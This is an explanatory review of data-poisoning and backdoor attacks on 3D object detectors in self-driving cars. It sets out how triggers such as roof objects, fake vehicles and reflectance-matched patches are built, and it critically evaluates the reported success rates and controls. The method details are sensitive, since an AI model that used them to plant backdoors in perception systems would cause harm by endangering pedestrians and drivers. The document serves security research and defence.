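# Data poisoning of 3D object detection in self-driving cars and its effect on safety

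## How self-driving cars detect objects in 3D and how bad data reaches the detector

A self-driving car finds nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with a 3D object detector, a neural network that takes in data from the car's sensors. For each object it finds, the detector outputs a box in space (position, size and heading), a class such as "car" or "cyclist", and a confidence score. Planning software uses these boxes to predict how the surrounding traffic will move and to pick a path, which control software turns into steering, acceleration and braking. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) review 48 studies of attacks on this chain and point out that every module relies on the output of the one before. For example, if the planner receives no box for a stopped car, it will not brake for it.

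Engineers train a detector on a large collection of recorded scenes in which someone has already marked the right boxes, so the quality of the detector depends on the quality of that collection. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the collection so that the trained detector fails in a way that suits the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) describe their study, *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, as the first on LiDAR object detectors, so the literature on poisoning in self-driving cars is only a few years old.

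### What the sensors record

LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and measures distance from the reflections. Each reflection becomes a point with three coordinates and an intensity, and the points from one sweep form a point cloud. A camera records a flat grid of coloured pixels without distances.

This research often uses two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI, which Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun introduced in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2012), has 7,481 training scans and 7,518 test scans with matching camera images, from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. The larger nuScenes dataset, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues describe in *nuScenes* (2019), has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with 1.4 million boxes in 40,000 labelled frames.

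The KITTI car carried a LiDAR with 64 laser beams that turned ten times a second, had a range of 100 m and returned more than a million points a second. The nuScenes cars used 32 beams at 20 turns a second, with a range of up to 70 m and an error of about 2 cm. These sensors measure distance very accurately, but their points are sparse. At 1.4 million points a second, the nuScenes sensor returns at most 70,000 points per turn, while a single image from one of the car's six cameras has 1.44 million pixels. Distant objects also return far fewer points than near ones. Caesar and colleagues counted up to 12,000 LiDAR points on an object 3 m away and up to about 100 on one at 80 m. A detector may have only a few dozen points from which to recognise a distant car, so a few more or fewer can matter.

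Cameras make up for some of this by capturing edges, colour and lighting, which help to tell a cyclist from a post. But they are weak at measuring depth and perform poorly in the dark.

### One scan through a detector

A point cloud is an unordered list of points, but most vision networks need a grid. Zhang and colleagues sort LiDAR detectors into three families by how they handle this mismatch. Projection-based detectors flatten the cloud into a 2D image. Voxel-based detectors divide space into small blocks (voxels) and learn features for each block. Point-based detectors work on the points directly.

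PointPillars (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) is a good example because it is simple and its designers published every step. It divides the ground into squares 16 cm on a side and treats everything above each square as one vertical column, or pillar. A pillar is in effect a voxel with no height limit. A KITTI scan fills only about 6,000 to 9,000 pillars, leaving some 97% of the grid empty.

Each point starts with four numbers, its three coordinates and its reflectance. The software adds five more, which give the point's offsets from the average position of the points in its pillar and from the pillar's centre. A small network turns these nine numbers into 64 features. Each of the pillar's features is then set to the highest value among its points, so a handful of points can determine a pillar's features even when it contains many others. The result is an image of the scene from above, with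 64 channels instead of a photograph's three.

The remaining steps are ordinary image recognition. A 2D convolutional network, the backbone, processes the overhead image at several resolutions and merges the results, so that each location has both fine detail and context. The last stage, the detection head, starts with preset boxes called anchors. The anchor for cars is 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and the head places it across the grid at two headings. For each anchor, the head outputs the probability that a car is there and corrections to the anchor's position, size and angle.

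Many anchors will fit the same car, so a clean-up step deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring box too much. Finally, the software drops every box whose confidence falls below a threshold that the developers choose. Lowering the threshold makes the car more likely to brake for objects that do not exist, and raising it makes the car more likely to miss real ones. An attacker can make a car vanish from the detector's output by pushing its score below the threshold, even if some evidence of the car remains.

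PointPillars processes 62 LiDAR scans a second, compared with 4.4 for VoxelNet, an earlier voxel-based detector. If a LiDAR turns 10 or 20 times a second, the detector has to process at least that many scans a second to keep up.

### Where the camera joins in

Many cars combine data from the two sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues distinguish two main designs. In late fusion, one detector processes the image, another processes the point cloud, and other software pairs their boxes when they overlap enough. In early fusion, the system merges the data before any detector produces a box.

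*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to bring camera information into 3D space. The software uses the known positions of the two sensors to project the LiDAR points onto the image plane. An image network extracts features from the camera picture, and the software attaches to each LiDAR point the features at the spot where it landed. The rest of the detector then runs much as before, but on points that also carry camera information.

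As a result, camera features reach the 3D stage only where a LiDAR point falls, so most of the image is left out. The points also fall in slightly different places from scan to scan. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that this gives fused detectors some protection against attacks designed for cameras alone, but also showed that an attacker can get around it.

### How benchmarks count a miss

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the labelled ones. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

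Take a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and a predicted box of exactly the right size and heading that sits 1 m too far forward. The two boxes share 3.5 m of length, so their common footprint is 3.5 × 1.8 = 6.3 m². Each footprint is 8.1 m², and together they cover 8.1 + 8.1 − 6.3 = 9.9 m². The IoU is 6.3 / 9.9, or 0.64. (Height cancels out as long as both boxes are equally tall and stand at the same level.)

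KITTI's rules page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. That page covers 2D boxes in the image. The 3D benchmark, described in *Object Detection Evaluation*, uses the overlap of boxes in space, and researchers apply the same percentages there. The box in the example therefore counts against the detector twice, as a missed car and as a false alarm, even though a planner that received it could still brake for the car.

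If a predicted box is shifted by *s* metres along a side of length *L* but is otherwise correct, the IoU is (*L* − *s*) / (*L* + *s*). Under KITTI's thresholds, the box for this car can therefore be off by 0.79 m lengthwise but only 0.32 m sideways, and the box for a pedestrian 0.6 m wide can be off by only 0.2 m sideways.

nuScenes drops IoU for this reason among others. Caesar and colleagues note that a small position error on a pedestrian or a bicycle can bring the overlap to zero, and they match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead, at limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The misplaced car box fails at 0.5 m, passes at 2 and 4 m, and sits exactly on the limit at 1 m. The same output is therefore a miss on KITTI and mostly a hit on nuScenes, which is worth remembering whenever two studies report failure rates on different datasets.

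After matching detections to real objects, researchers calculate recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision, so they plot precision against recall over all thresholds and take the area under the curve, called the average precision. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over object classes, and in nuScenes over the four distance limits as well. In October 2019, KITTI moved from 11 sampling points on the curve to 40, so older and newer scores are not quite comparable.

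Recall is a more direct measure of safety than mAP, because a missed pedestrian lowers recall. Most papers report mAP, which is an average over thousands of objects. A fault that appears only under rare conditions hardly changes mAP, and has no effect on it if those conditions never occur in the test set.

### From the recording car to the training run

Caesar and colleagues built their dataset in stages broadly similar to those of a company's own pipeline. Two small electric cars drove around Boston and Singapore. The team picked 15 hours of driving from a much larger set of recordings, then chose the dataset's 1,000 scenes from those hours by hand. They sampled two frames a second, and expert annotators drew a box around every object in 23 classes, with several rounds of checking.

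At the recording stage, even someone without access to the car or its data can alter the training data by parking an odd-looking vehicle where a recording car will pass. Someone with access to the car or its upload link can also edit the scan files directly. Zhang and colleagues also consider companies that collect scans from owners of self-driving cars. These owners usually supply the boxes too, so one dishonest contributor controls both the scene and its labels.

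The dataset team then selects a fraction of its recordings to keep. The nuScenes team, for example, looked for rare object types, dangerous situations and scenes that might be hard for an automated car. An employee could slip frames in or leave them out at this stage. A staged scene might also be selected without an employee's help, since the team is looking for unusual scenes.

Labelling is expensive, and companies commonly automate part of it. A large, slow detector proposes boxes offline, and people correct them. Anyone who controls this detector can make it skip or shrink certain objects, and any errors the human checkers miss end up in the labels. Developers can also use simple interpolation to fill in boxes between labelled frames. Caesar and colleagues found that this works reliably for going from two frames a second up to 10 or 20, but one false box then affects several frames around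 it.

The human annotators may be employees or a supplier's staff. They can delete a box, resize it or give it the wrong class, but they normally cannot change the scan. For KITTI, Geiger and colleagues hired annotators instead of crowd-sourcing the labels online, and gave them a tool that showed the laser points and camera images together. They did this for quality, but hiring annotators also reduces the number of people who can change the labels.

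Developers then merge their own data with public datasets and data from suppliers. Whoever publishes or hosts a dataset can change both its scans and its labels, and every team that downloads it afterward gets the altered data. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models.

The last stage is training. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often rent training services from a cloud provider, whose staff could poison the dataset where it is stored. An attacker at this stage could also alter the training code or the network's parameters instead of the data, which NIST's taxonomy counts as a separate kind of attack called model poisoning. None of this means that anyone has attacked a car maker in these ways, but protecting one stage leaves several others open.

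### What poisoned data does to a network

The crudest form of poisoning lowers a detector's overall accuracy. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it makes the model useless to the people who rely on it. For example, an attacker who randomly relabels enough cars as pedestrians will lower the detector's recall and mAP. But Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually catch this by monitoring standard accuracy metrics, and a car maker is unlikely to ship a detector whose accuracy has visibly dropped.

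A backdoor is harder to notice because the fault that the attacker trains into the network stays inactive until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger might be an object in the scene or a mark in the camera image. Without it, the detector works normally and passes its tests.

The attacker's method depends on which stages they can reach. In dirty-label poisoning, they put the trigger into some training scenes and falsify the labels there, for example by deleting the box of the car that carries the trigger. A contributor who supplies both scans and boxes can do this alone. In clean-label poisoning, they alter only the scene, and every label stays correct. An attacker in the street is limited to this method, because honest annotators will label whatever the car recorded. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, according to Vassilev and colleagues,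 but they are more realistic because they assume less about the attacker.

Deleting a car's box from the training labels removes one example of a car and also trains the detector to treat that car as background. During training, a detector like PointPillars counts an anchor as a positive example if it overlaps a labelled car by more than 0.6 IoU, and as a negative example if its best overlap is below 0.45. When the label is deleted, the car is still in the point cloud, but the anchors on it turn from positives into negatives, so training pushes their confidence down. Shrinking a box instead affects the part of the training error that measures position and size, which teaches the detector to report a smaller object than the one on the road.

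Chaturvedi and colleagues write the general objective as a sum of two parts:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} L\big(f(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{(x',y')\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} L\big(f(x'),\,y'\big)$$

Here *f* is the detector, *x* is a clean scene and *y* is its correct labels, while *x′* is a scene with the trigger and *y′* is the labels the attacker wants. *L* is the loss, which training minimizes. The objective is the ordinary training loss on a dataset that contains both clean frames and frames with the trigger, so the developer trains the detector as usual and the attacker doesn't need to take part.

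One network can satisfy both parts because the trigger is a feature that predicts the label, and training finds such features. Suppose first that the attacker deletes the boxes of 1% of cars at random, with no trigger. Cars that look alike then have conflicting labels, 99 with a box for every one without. Under the plain logarithmic loss that many classifiers use, the network minimizes its loss by giving all of them a confidence of 0.99. (PointPillars uses a modified loss, so the exact value would differ.) That is still far above any sensible threshold, so the attack fails. Now suppose that the attacker instead deletes the boxes of exactly the cars that have the trigger. The labels no longer conflict, so the network can give ordinary cars a confidence near 1 and triggered cars a confidence near 0, which makes both sums small at once.

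This also explains why an attack could plausibly work at a small poisoning rate, which is the share of training frames that the attacker has altered. Researchers often train on 3,712 of KITTI's frames and keep the rest of the official training set for validation, so a 1% rate is 37 frames. The thousands of clean frames don't show the detector what a car with the trigger looks like, so the 37 poisoned frames only have to be consistent with each other. Only experiments can show how few frames are enough in practice.

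This argument applies less directly to clean-label poisoning, because *y′* is then the correct label and the second sum contains no false target. The attacker must instead pair the trigger with one correct label so often that the network learns to treat the trigger as evidence for that label. On the road, the trigger then appears in scenes where that label is wrong.

### Poisoning and run-time attacks

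An attacker can also try to make a car miss an obstacle by interfering with its sensors while it drives, without touching the training data. In one such attack, called spoofing, the attacker fires laser pulses at the LiDAR so that it records points that are not there. Khan and colleagues list poisoning and spoofing side by side as types of attack on perception. NIST's taxonomy (current edition March 2025) separates them by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while the model is still learning. Once the model is fixed and deployed, altering its inputs to change its predictions is called evasion.

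A run-time sensor attack generally affects the cars within the attacker's reach, and the detector works as before once the attack stops. A poisoned detector reaches every car that installs the software release, and the fault remains until the developer finds it and retrains the detector. The defences also differ and fall to different teams: checking the consistency of incoming sensor data for run-time attacks, and checking the origin of training data for poisoning.

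Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at test time. The attacker must get poisoned frames into the dataset and later put the trigger in front of the car. Many months may pass between the two steps, and the developer may have replaced the data or the network in the meantime. A backdoor is therefore a good deal harder to carry out than the training experiment alone might suggest.

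### Attack success rate and the clean-model control

Most backdoor studies report an attack success rate, the share of triggered objects on which the detector fails as the attacker intended. Definitions of failure vary, so two attacks with the same 90% success rate can pose very different dangers. One study may count a car as hidden when no box above a certain confidence remains, and another when no remaining box reaches a certain IoU. Under the second rule, with KITTI's threshold, the car box that was 1 m too far forward would count as a successful attack. A study of shrunken boxes needs a different rule.

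A physical trigger, such as an object fixed to a car, alters the car's outline in the point cloud and may block some of the points that the detector relies on, so even a detector trained on clean data might miss the car. Such detectors also make mistakes when no trigger is present. On KITTI's test set in 2018, PointPillars scored an average precision of 86 for cars at moderate difficulty in bird's-eye view, and only 50 for pedestrians.

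A clean-model control deals with this. The researchers train a second detector of the same design on the unpoisoned data and show it the same triggered scenes. Invented numbers make the logic plain. Each cell gives the cars missed out of 100:

| | No trigger | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on clean data | 8 | 35 |
| Detector trained on poisoned data | 10 | 90 |

Poisoning accounts for 55 of the 90 missed cars in the bottom right cell, because the clean detector misses the other 35 too. A paper that reported only that cell would give a success rate of 90% and overstate the effect of poisoning. The top row shows that the object alone makes the clean detector miss 27 more cars, so it is a modest run-time attack even without poisoning. In ordinary testing, the developer would see only the left column, where the poisoned detector misses two more cars in 100 than the clean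 one. That difference is small enough to be mistaken for chance variation between two training runs.

If the top right cell had been 85, the conclusion would instead be that the trigger hides cars from nearly any detector and that securing the training data does almost nothing to reduce the risk.

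## Road tests with detectors trained on poisoned LiDAR scans

A backdoor that works on recorded scans can still fail on the road. Researchers can use software to place a trigger's points exactly where they want them in a recorded scan. In a road test, the LiDAR has to detect a physical object from changing distances and angles, and the resulting points have to resemble the training trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor.

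Zhang and colleagues tested a poisoned detector by driving a car with a LiDAR towards a sedan with an ordinary object on its roof as the trigger. In *MOBA* (short for "material-oriented backdoor attack"), Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller trigger on outdoor scans they recorded themselves. Both teams trained their detectors on KITTI scans with simulated triggers and used real objects only for testing.

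### An ordinary object on the roof

In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is a dishonest contributor of LiDAR scans and bounding boxes who cannot see other contributors' data or interfere with the training run. The attacker knows the detector's architecture, either because the developer uses open-source driving software or because an employee leaked it. The attacker can therefore train a similar detector, called a surrogate, and use it to plan the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud and sabotage between rival companies as possible motives.

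An attacker can add a trigger to a photograph by recolouring a few pixels. In a LiDAR scan, the points on a car follow its shape, so moving them in the real world would mean reshaping the bodywork. It is much easier to add points by putting an object on the car. The team simulated this in the training scans with ray casting, which traces imaginary laser beams to the object's surface and places points roughly where a real LiDAR would record them from different viewing directions.

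The object's position matters because a LiDAR detector recognises a car mainly from where the laser points fall on it. Most of the experiments used the detector PIXOR, which divides the scene into cells and, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, registers only whether each cell contains a point. An object on the roof becomes part of the car's outline, while one beside the road fills cells outside it. Other traffic also rarely blocks the view of an object on the roof.

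Even on the roof, the object could go in many places, so the team used the surrogate to find the position where adding it changed the car's learned features the most. They averaged the change over many scenes so that one position would work on different streets. A large change plausibly helps because the poisoned detector has to distinguish cars with the trigger from cars without it, which is easier when their features are far apart.

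For the KITTI experiments, the clean training set had 3,187 scans. In each poisoned scan, the team added the object to two-thirds of the vehicles and removed their bounding boxes. The team then tested PIXOR on 100 other scans, with the object on every vehicle. At a poisoning rate of 14%, or about 520 poisoned scans, the detector missed 92% of these vehicles. When the object was at a random spot on the roof instead, it missed 74%. The smallest of three objects hid 71% of the vehicles at the chosen position and 53% at random ones. Choosing the position well increased the share of hidden vehicles by 18 percentage points in both cases, but random placement still hid most of them.

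The attack also worked with less poison, hiding more than half of the vehicles at a poisoning rate of 2%, or about 65 scans, and more than 70% at a rate of 6%. Other detectors were somewhat harder to fool. At the 14% rate, the attack succeeded 83% of the time on PointPillars and 63% on VoxelNet. Zhang and colleagues suspect that VoxelNet did better because its training includes random changes to the scenes, which may teach it more robust features.

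The 92% attack also lowered the detector's recall on ordinary cars by 7 points. The paper treats any loss below 10 points as close to normal, which seems generous. A developer who compares each release with the previous one would probably notice 7 more missed cars in every hundred, even without knowing why. But the middle-sized object hid 85% of vehicles and lowered recall by only one point, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

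### Fake vehicles instead of missing boxes

If an attacker deletes a car's box, a person who looks through the poisoned scans will see a cluster of points that is plainly a car but, unlike the other cars, has no box around it. An automated check could also find the deletion by running an older detector over the new data and listing the cars that have no label.

The team's second version of the attack leaves every real car and its box unchanged. It adds fake vehicles that carry the trigger but have no boxes. Each fake is a cluster of points that does not look like a car to a person, but the surrogate extracts nearly the same features from it as from a car. The network therefore learns much the same thing from a fake with a trigger as from a real car with a trigger and a deleted box. The team places each fake in a part of the scan with a similar density of points so that it does not stand out.

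This version works less well because the features do not match perfectly. With three fakes for every real vehicle in the poisoned scans, it hid 75% of the test vehicles at the 14% rate, compared with 92% for deleted boxes. With one fake per vehicle, it hid 63%.

To find out whether people would notice the poisoning, the team recruited 50 participants online and asked them to identify all the vehicles in 50 poisoned scans, which contained 213 fake vehicles. Ten people looked at each scan. Participants recognised the fake vehicles in only 13.5% of observations.

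This is good evidence that an untrained person marking cars would leave most fakes unmarked, which is what the attacker needs. It is weaker evidence about trained reviewers, because the participants were looking for vehicles and had no reason to suspect tampering. A reviewer with the matching camera image, like the annotators who labelled KITTI, could also notice a cluster of points where the photograph shows an empty verge. The chance of spotting at least one fake also rises with the number of fakes in the dataset. If a reviewer had a 13.5% chance of spotting each fake independently, they would spot at least one in about 44% of scans that contain four.

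*Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) classes both this attack and MOBA as dirty-label poisoning, and leaves a physical test of its own clean-label attack to future work. The fake-vehicle version is a borderline case of dirty-label poisoning, since every real object keeps a correct box. But the attacker still has to edit the scan files, because the fake vehicles aren't in the street.

### The drives

For the road tests, Zhang and colleagues mounted a 64-beam LiDAR on the roof of a car and drove it towards a black Honda sedan, from 30 m away to 5 m, approaching from behind and from the left and right. The detector was again PIXOR with a 14% poisoning rate. They trained one pair of backdoored detectors with a bulky, box-like object as the trigger and another with a ball, then varied the conditions. The two right-hand columns give the share of scans in which the detector missed the sedan:

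| Test | Scans | Boxes deleted in training | Fake vehicles in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulky object, as in training | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Same object, slightly out of position | 427 | 92% | 89% |
| Same object, sedan moving | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Replaced by a cube-shaped object | 194 | 76% | 68% |
| Replaced by a smaller object | 191 | 76% | 65% |
| Ball, as in training | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Ball, out of position | 152 | 90% | not reported |
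| Ball, another car passing | 177 | 92% | 90% |

Without the object, the poisoned detectors' recall on the sedan was 6 or 7 points lower than a normally trained detector's in the first test, and less than 10 points lower for the ball detectors. In the example with the passing car, the detector missed the sedan but still found the other car.

These results show fairly convincingly that a detector can learn a trigger from simulated points on KITTI scans and then respond to a real object scanned by a different LiDAR in a different place. The trigger also works when the setup is somewhat inexact, although using a substitute object reduces its effectiveness by 20 points or more.

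It is much harder to say how often the attack would work on other roads. A LiDAR that turns ten times a second collects 187 scans in under 19 seconds, and neighbouring scans show the same car from almost the same angle. If the detector misses the sedan in one scan, it will very likely miss it in the next. Statisticians correct for this kind of repetition by calculating an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

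Here *n* is the number of scans, *m* is the number of scans per approach, and *ρ* is the correlation between scans from the same approach. The study gives the three directions but not the number of runs. If the 187 scans came from three approaches of about 62 each, even a weak correlation of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 26 independent scans, and a correlation of 0.5 to about 6. The usual margin of error around 96% would be roughly 3 points for 187 independent scans and 7 or 8 points for 26, and it would be of little use for 6.

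No such correction can make up for the lack of variety in the tests. They used one target car, and the eight rows together contain 1,714 scans of it. A van or a lorry has a different roof and returns a different pattern of points. The tests also covered only distances up to 30 m, although the LiDAR had a range of 120 m. A car at normal road speed needs to detect an obstacle well before it is 30 m away.

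The detector was also not connected to a planner or braking system, so the tests don't show whether a car would have slowed down. In the first test, the detector found the sedan in about 4% of scans, or seven or eight scans. A planner that remembers recent detections might have slowed the car if those scans came early in the approach, but the detections would have been useless if they all came in the last few metres. The published rates are averages over the whole approach, so they don't show when the detections occurred.

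### How much of this is poisoning?

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on clean data but tested it only on scans without the trigger, to measure how much the backdoor reduces recall. It is therefore unknown how often a clean PIXOR would have missed the sedan with the same object on its roof.

An older study of run-time attacks gives a rough idea of the effect. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) placed simulated furniture and sports equipment on the roofs of cars in KITTI scans and ran a PIXOR detector trained on clean data. Depending on the object, the detector missed 14% to 27% of the cars it had found without the object. A plain sphere had little effect on a variant of the same detector. The study counted a car as found only if the predicted box's overlap with the true box (IoU) was above 0.7, so the detector may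 still have drawn a slightly misplaced box around some of the "missed" cars.

Even if the bulky object on the Honda had the worst of these effects, poisoning would still account for about 69 of the 96 points. Zhang and colleagues' KITTI results also support this. With the same object on the same kind of scans, the attack's success rate rose from just over half at a 2% poisoning rate to 92% at 14%. The object alone cannot explain that rise, so it must come from the training data.

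Another of their results suggests that objects other than the trained trigger can activate the backdoor. A detector trained with a cube as the trigger missed 68% of vehicles carrying a cube, but 91% of vehicles carrying a larger sphere. A detector trained with a mid-sized sphere missed 85% of vehicles carrying that sphere and 94% of those carrying a bigger one. If the network had learned one particular shape, the matching object should have worked best. It may instead have learned that a car with something large on its roof is background, or large objects may simply hide cars better from any detector. Only a control test with a clean model can separate these explanations. The difference matters for safety because, if the first is correct, a poisoned detector could miss a car with luggage on its roof even with no attacker nearby.

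### Why simulated triggers fail on real sensors

Zhang and colleagues' trigger transferred easily from simulation to the road. It only had to put points in the right cells for PIXOR to recognise it, and a bulky object does that almost regardless of its material. The MOBA team wanted a trigger small enough to go unnoticed on a car. A small, flat object hardly changes the car's outline, so the detector has to recognise it partly by how brightly it reflects the laser.

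A careless simulation can get an object's brightness wrong. PointPillars, for example, takes in each point's reflectance along with its coordinates, so the network learns the simulated brightness as part of the pattern. If the real object is much darker in the scan, it won't match the pattern the detector learned. Brightness depends on the surface and on the angle of the laser beam. Shiny surfaces send back a strong signal when the beam hits them head-on and very little otherwise. Matt, rough surfaces scatter light in many directions, so some of it returns to the sensor from most angles.

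Distance causes a second mismatch. If the simulated trigger has the same number of points at every distance, the network learns a dense patch that no LiDAR would record on a faraway car.

Chaturvedi and colleagues used optical data to compare candidate surfaces for the trigger and favoured those that scatter light evenly. They then calculated the trigger's brightness with a standard formula for rough surfaces. The recorded scans do not contain the angles this formula needs, so they averaged over them, giving each surface a single brightness value for all viewing directions. Finally, they simulated fewer points at greater distances, as in real scans.

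Unlike Zhang's attacker, theirs does not know the detector's architecture and works by altering a public dataset. The attacker does need to know the wavelength of the car's laser, since reflectance varies with wavelength, but manufacturers often publish this figure.

The team trained detectors on the usual 3,712 KITTI scans, about 557 (15%) of them poisoned. For testing, they mounted a LiDAR above a camera, following KITTI's layout, and attached the trigger to a vehicle. They recorded about 500 pairs of scans and images outdoors at various distances and angles, and labelled them by hand. As in the earlier study, the detectors were not connected to a planner or brakes.

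Leaving out either part of the simulation made the attack weaker. Without modelled brightness, the success rate fell from 94% to 57% on SECOND, another LiDAR detector, and from 90% to 53% on PointPillars, but only from 94% to 84% on VoxelNet. Without the distance correction, it fell by 5 to 14 percentage points across the three detectors. Brightness therefore accounts for a large part of the gap between simulation and road on SECOND and PointPillars, and a modest part on VoxelNet.

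The physical model behind this is less convincing than the results. Its top-ranked surface did best on the road, at 96%, but the one ranked second out of four did worst, at 37%, behind printed paper copies at 46% to 51%. The exact brightness may also matter less than the paper implies. In a test on a detector that combines LiDAR and camera, the success rate was 95.9% with calculated brightness, 91.8% with random brightness, and 79.6% with a single arbitrary value. Random values may teach the network to accept a range of brightnesses that includes the real one.

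### What MOBA's 93.5% measures

The headline result, in both the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 and the longer preprint, is an attack success rate of 93.5%. This is the mean of four detectors' scores (93.87%, 94.00%, 90.23% and 95.91%) in an attack that shrinks the boxes in the training labels instead of deleting them. It does not measure the share of cars that the detectors missed.

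A box that is too small still marks an object for the planner, though it can be dangerous, for example if it leads the planner to pass too close. Chaturvedi and colleagues define success in this attack as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, yet many of the figures look like simple counts. 95.91% matches 47 out of 49, 91.83% matches 45, and 79.59% matches 39. The rates for three viewing directions fit 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28, and these denominators also add up to 49. Many of the reported rates therefore probably rest on 49 cases, even though the team collected about 500 samples. If so, calculated brightness beat random brightness by two cases.

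The results at different distances also look odd. The full attack succeeded every time at close and far range but only 80% of the time at middle range. Without the distance correction, it succeeded 69% of the time at close range, 30% at middle range and 69% at far range. If sparse points at long range were the main problem, the attack should have done worst at far range, and it is unclear why it did worst at middle range instead.

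The paper also reports that MOBA far outperforms earlier attacks. On the three LiDAR-only detectors, the re-created version of Zhang and colleagues' method averaged 39%, and BadLiDet, a 2023 attack that makes small changes to the point cloud, averaged 45%. (The paper's text gives "averages" of 49.72% and 43.28%, but these are the VoxelNet results alone, with the two methods' names swapped.) To keep the comparison even, Chaturvedi and colleagues gave every method MOBA's small trigger. That is reasonable for testing how well each method simulates such a trigger, but it removes the bulky object that Zhang and colleagues' attack depends on, so the 39% does not contradict the 96% from their drives.

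MOBA also lacks a clean-model control, but this comparison comes close to one. On the outdoor scans with the trigger, the SECOND detector poisoned by the re-created Zhang method still had an mAP of 87%, not far below the roughly 90% that MOBA's detectors reached on clean data. The SECOND detector poisoned by MOBA scored 0.8% on the same scans. Evidently the object itself does not hide or distort the car much, and the low score comes from the training data.

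The detector with an mAP of 87% is working almost normally, yet it has an attack success rate of 34%. A success rate in the thirties may therefore mean very little, and part of the 46% to 51% for paper copies could be the same background error. The fall in mAP is better evidence that MOBA works than the 93.5% success rate.

The attack succeeds less often at lower poisoning rates, but it still works. On VoxelNet, the success rate was 90% at a 10% poisoning rate and 70% at 5%.

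### Adding a camera

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested whether using a camera as well as LiDAR would stop the box-shrinking attack. They used MVX-Net, an extension of VoxelNet that adds image features to the LiDAR data, and put the trigger only in the point clouds, leaving the training images unchanged. The attack still succeeded 95.9% of the time.

In a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data, the camera is not an independent check, because one network learns from both sensors together. Each poisoned example contains a normal image of a car and LiDAR data with a bright patch, and labels the car with a box that is too small. The network learns to predict a box that is too small when it receives both inputs together.

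The camera may help more when the attacker wants the detector to miss the car completely. That attack succeeded 95% of the time on VoxelNet and 58% on MVX-Net. The image perhaps contains enough evidence of a car for MVX-Net to keep a box there, but the box may not be useful, since mAP on the triggered scans still fell by 99.8%. Neither team tested a system with a separate camera detector, which would not be trained on the poisoned LiDAR labels.

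Chaturvedi and colleagues call for defences that take surface materials into account but tested none. Their backdoor survived the routine measures against overfitting used in their training runs, such as random transformations and point sampling. Zhang and colleagues tried one defence, adding training scans of correctly labelled cars with harmless objects on their roofs. This weakened the attack but did not stop it.

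## Poisoning experiments on recorded LiDAR scans

Many studies of poisoned detectors use only recorded scans. The researchers insert the trigger digitally into both the training and test scans, so they can try hundreds of variations without building anything. However, Chaturvedi and colleagues found with MOBA that a digital trigger can fail on a real sensor.

*BadLiDet* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023) is a dirty-label attack that uses no trigger object. Parsons and Li describe it as small changes to the points of the raw scan, with no fixed shape, and write that it succeeds at a high rate on several detector designs. The version re-created in the MOBA experiments used MOBA's trigger, so its results are a poor guide to how well the original works.

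Small changes to individual points in a recorded scan are easy to make, but they are hard to reproduce on a street because each point's position depends on where the laser beam hits a surface. To use a backdoor triggered by these changes against a moving car, an attacker would probably need to combine the poisoning with a run-time sensor attack on the car's LiDAR.

BadLiDet, MOBA and the attack by Zhang and colleagues all rely on false labels. Parsons and Li consider this unrealistic. They argue that projects that accept labels from outsiders usually review them, and that companies that label their own data tightly control the process. If they are right, the threat depends largely on whether an attacker can poison the data without changing the labels.

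### How a correct label can teach a false association

Suppose an attacker adds a small ball to some of the tables in a training set and leaves their labels as "table". The network can learn to recognise these tables by their shape or by the ball. If it learns to rely on the ball, it will later classify a chair with a ball next to it as a table. But training is unlikely to make it rely on the ball if it can already recognise tables by their shape.

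The mathematics of training shows how little. Let *p* be the confidence that the network gives to the correct label and *z* the raw score from which it calculates *p*. Under the plain logarithmic loss,

$$L = -\log p, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right| = 1 - p$$

The second expression is how strongly one example pushes the network to change. A table that the network already recognises with 99% confidence has a push of 0.01, while one it recognises with only 50% confidence has a push of 0.5, fifty times as strong, and the network can reduce that error by learning the ball. A clean-label attacker therefore wants to put the trigger on examples that are hard to recognise without it.

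Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested data poisoning on point-cloud classifiers in *PointBA*. These classifiers receive the points of a single object and output only its category. Most of the objects were household items such as tables, lamps and toilets, each represented by 1,024 points without a surrounding street scene.

In the dirty-label version, the team put the trigger on 5% of the training objects and changed their labels. The four networks then gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 93% of triggered objects, even when the trigger was a slight rotation of the object with no added points.

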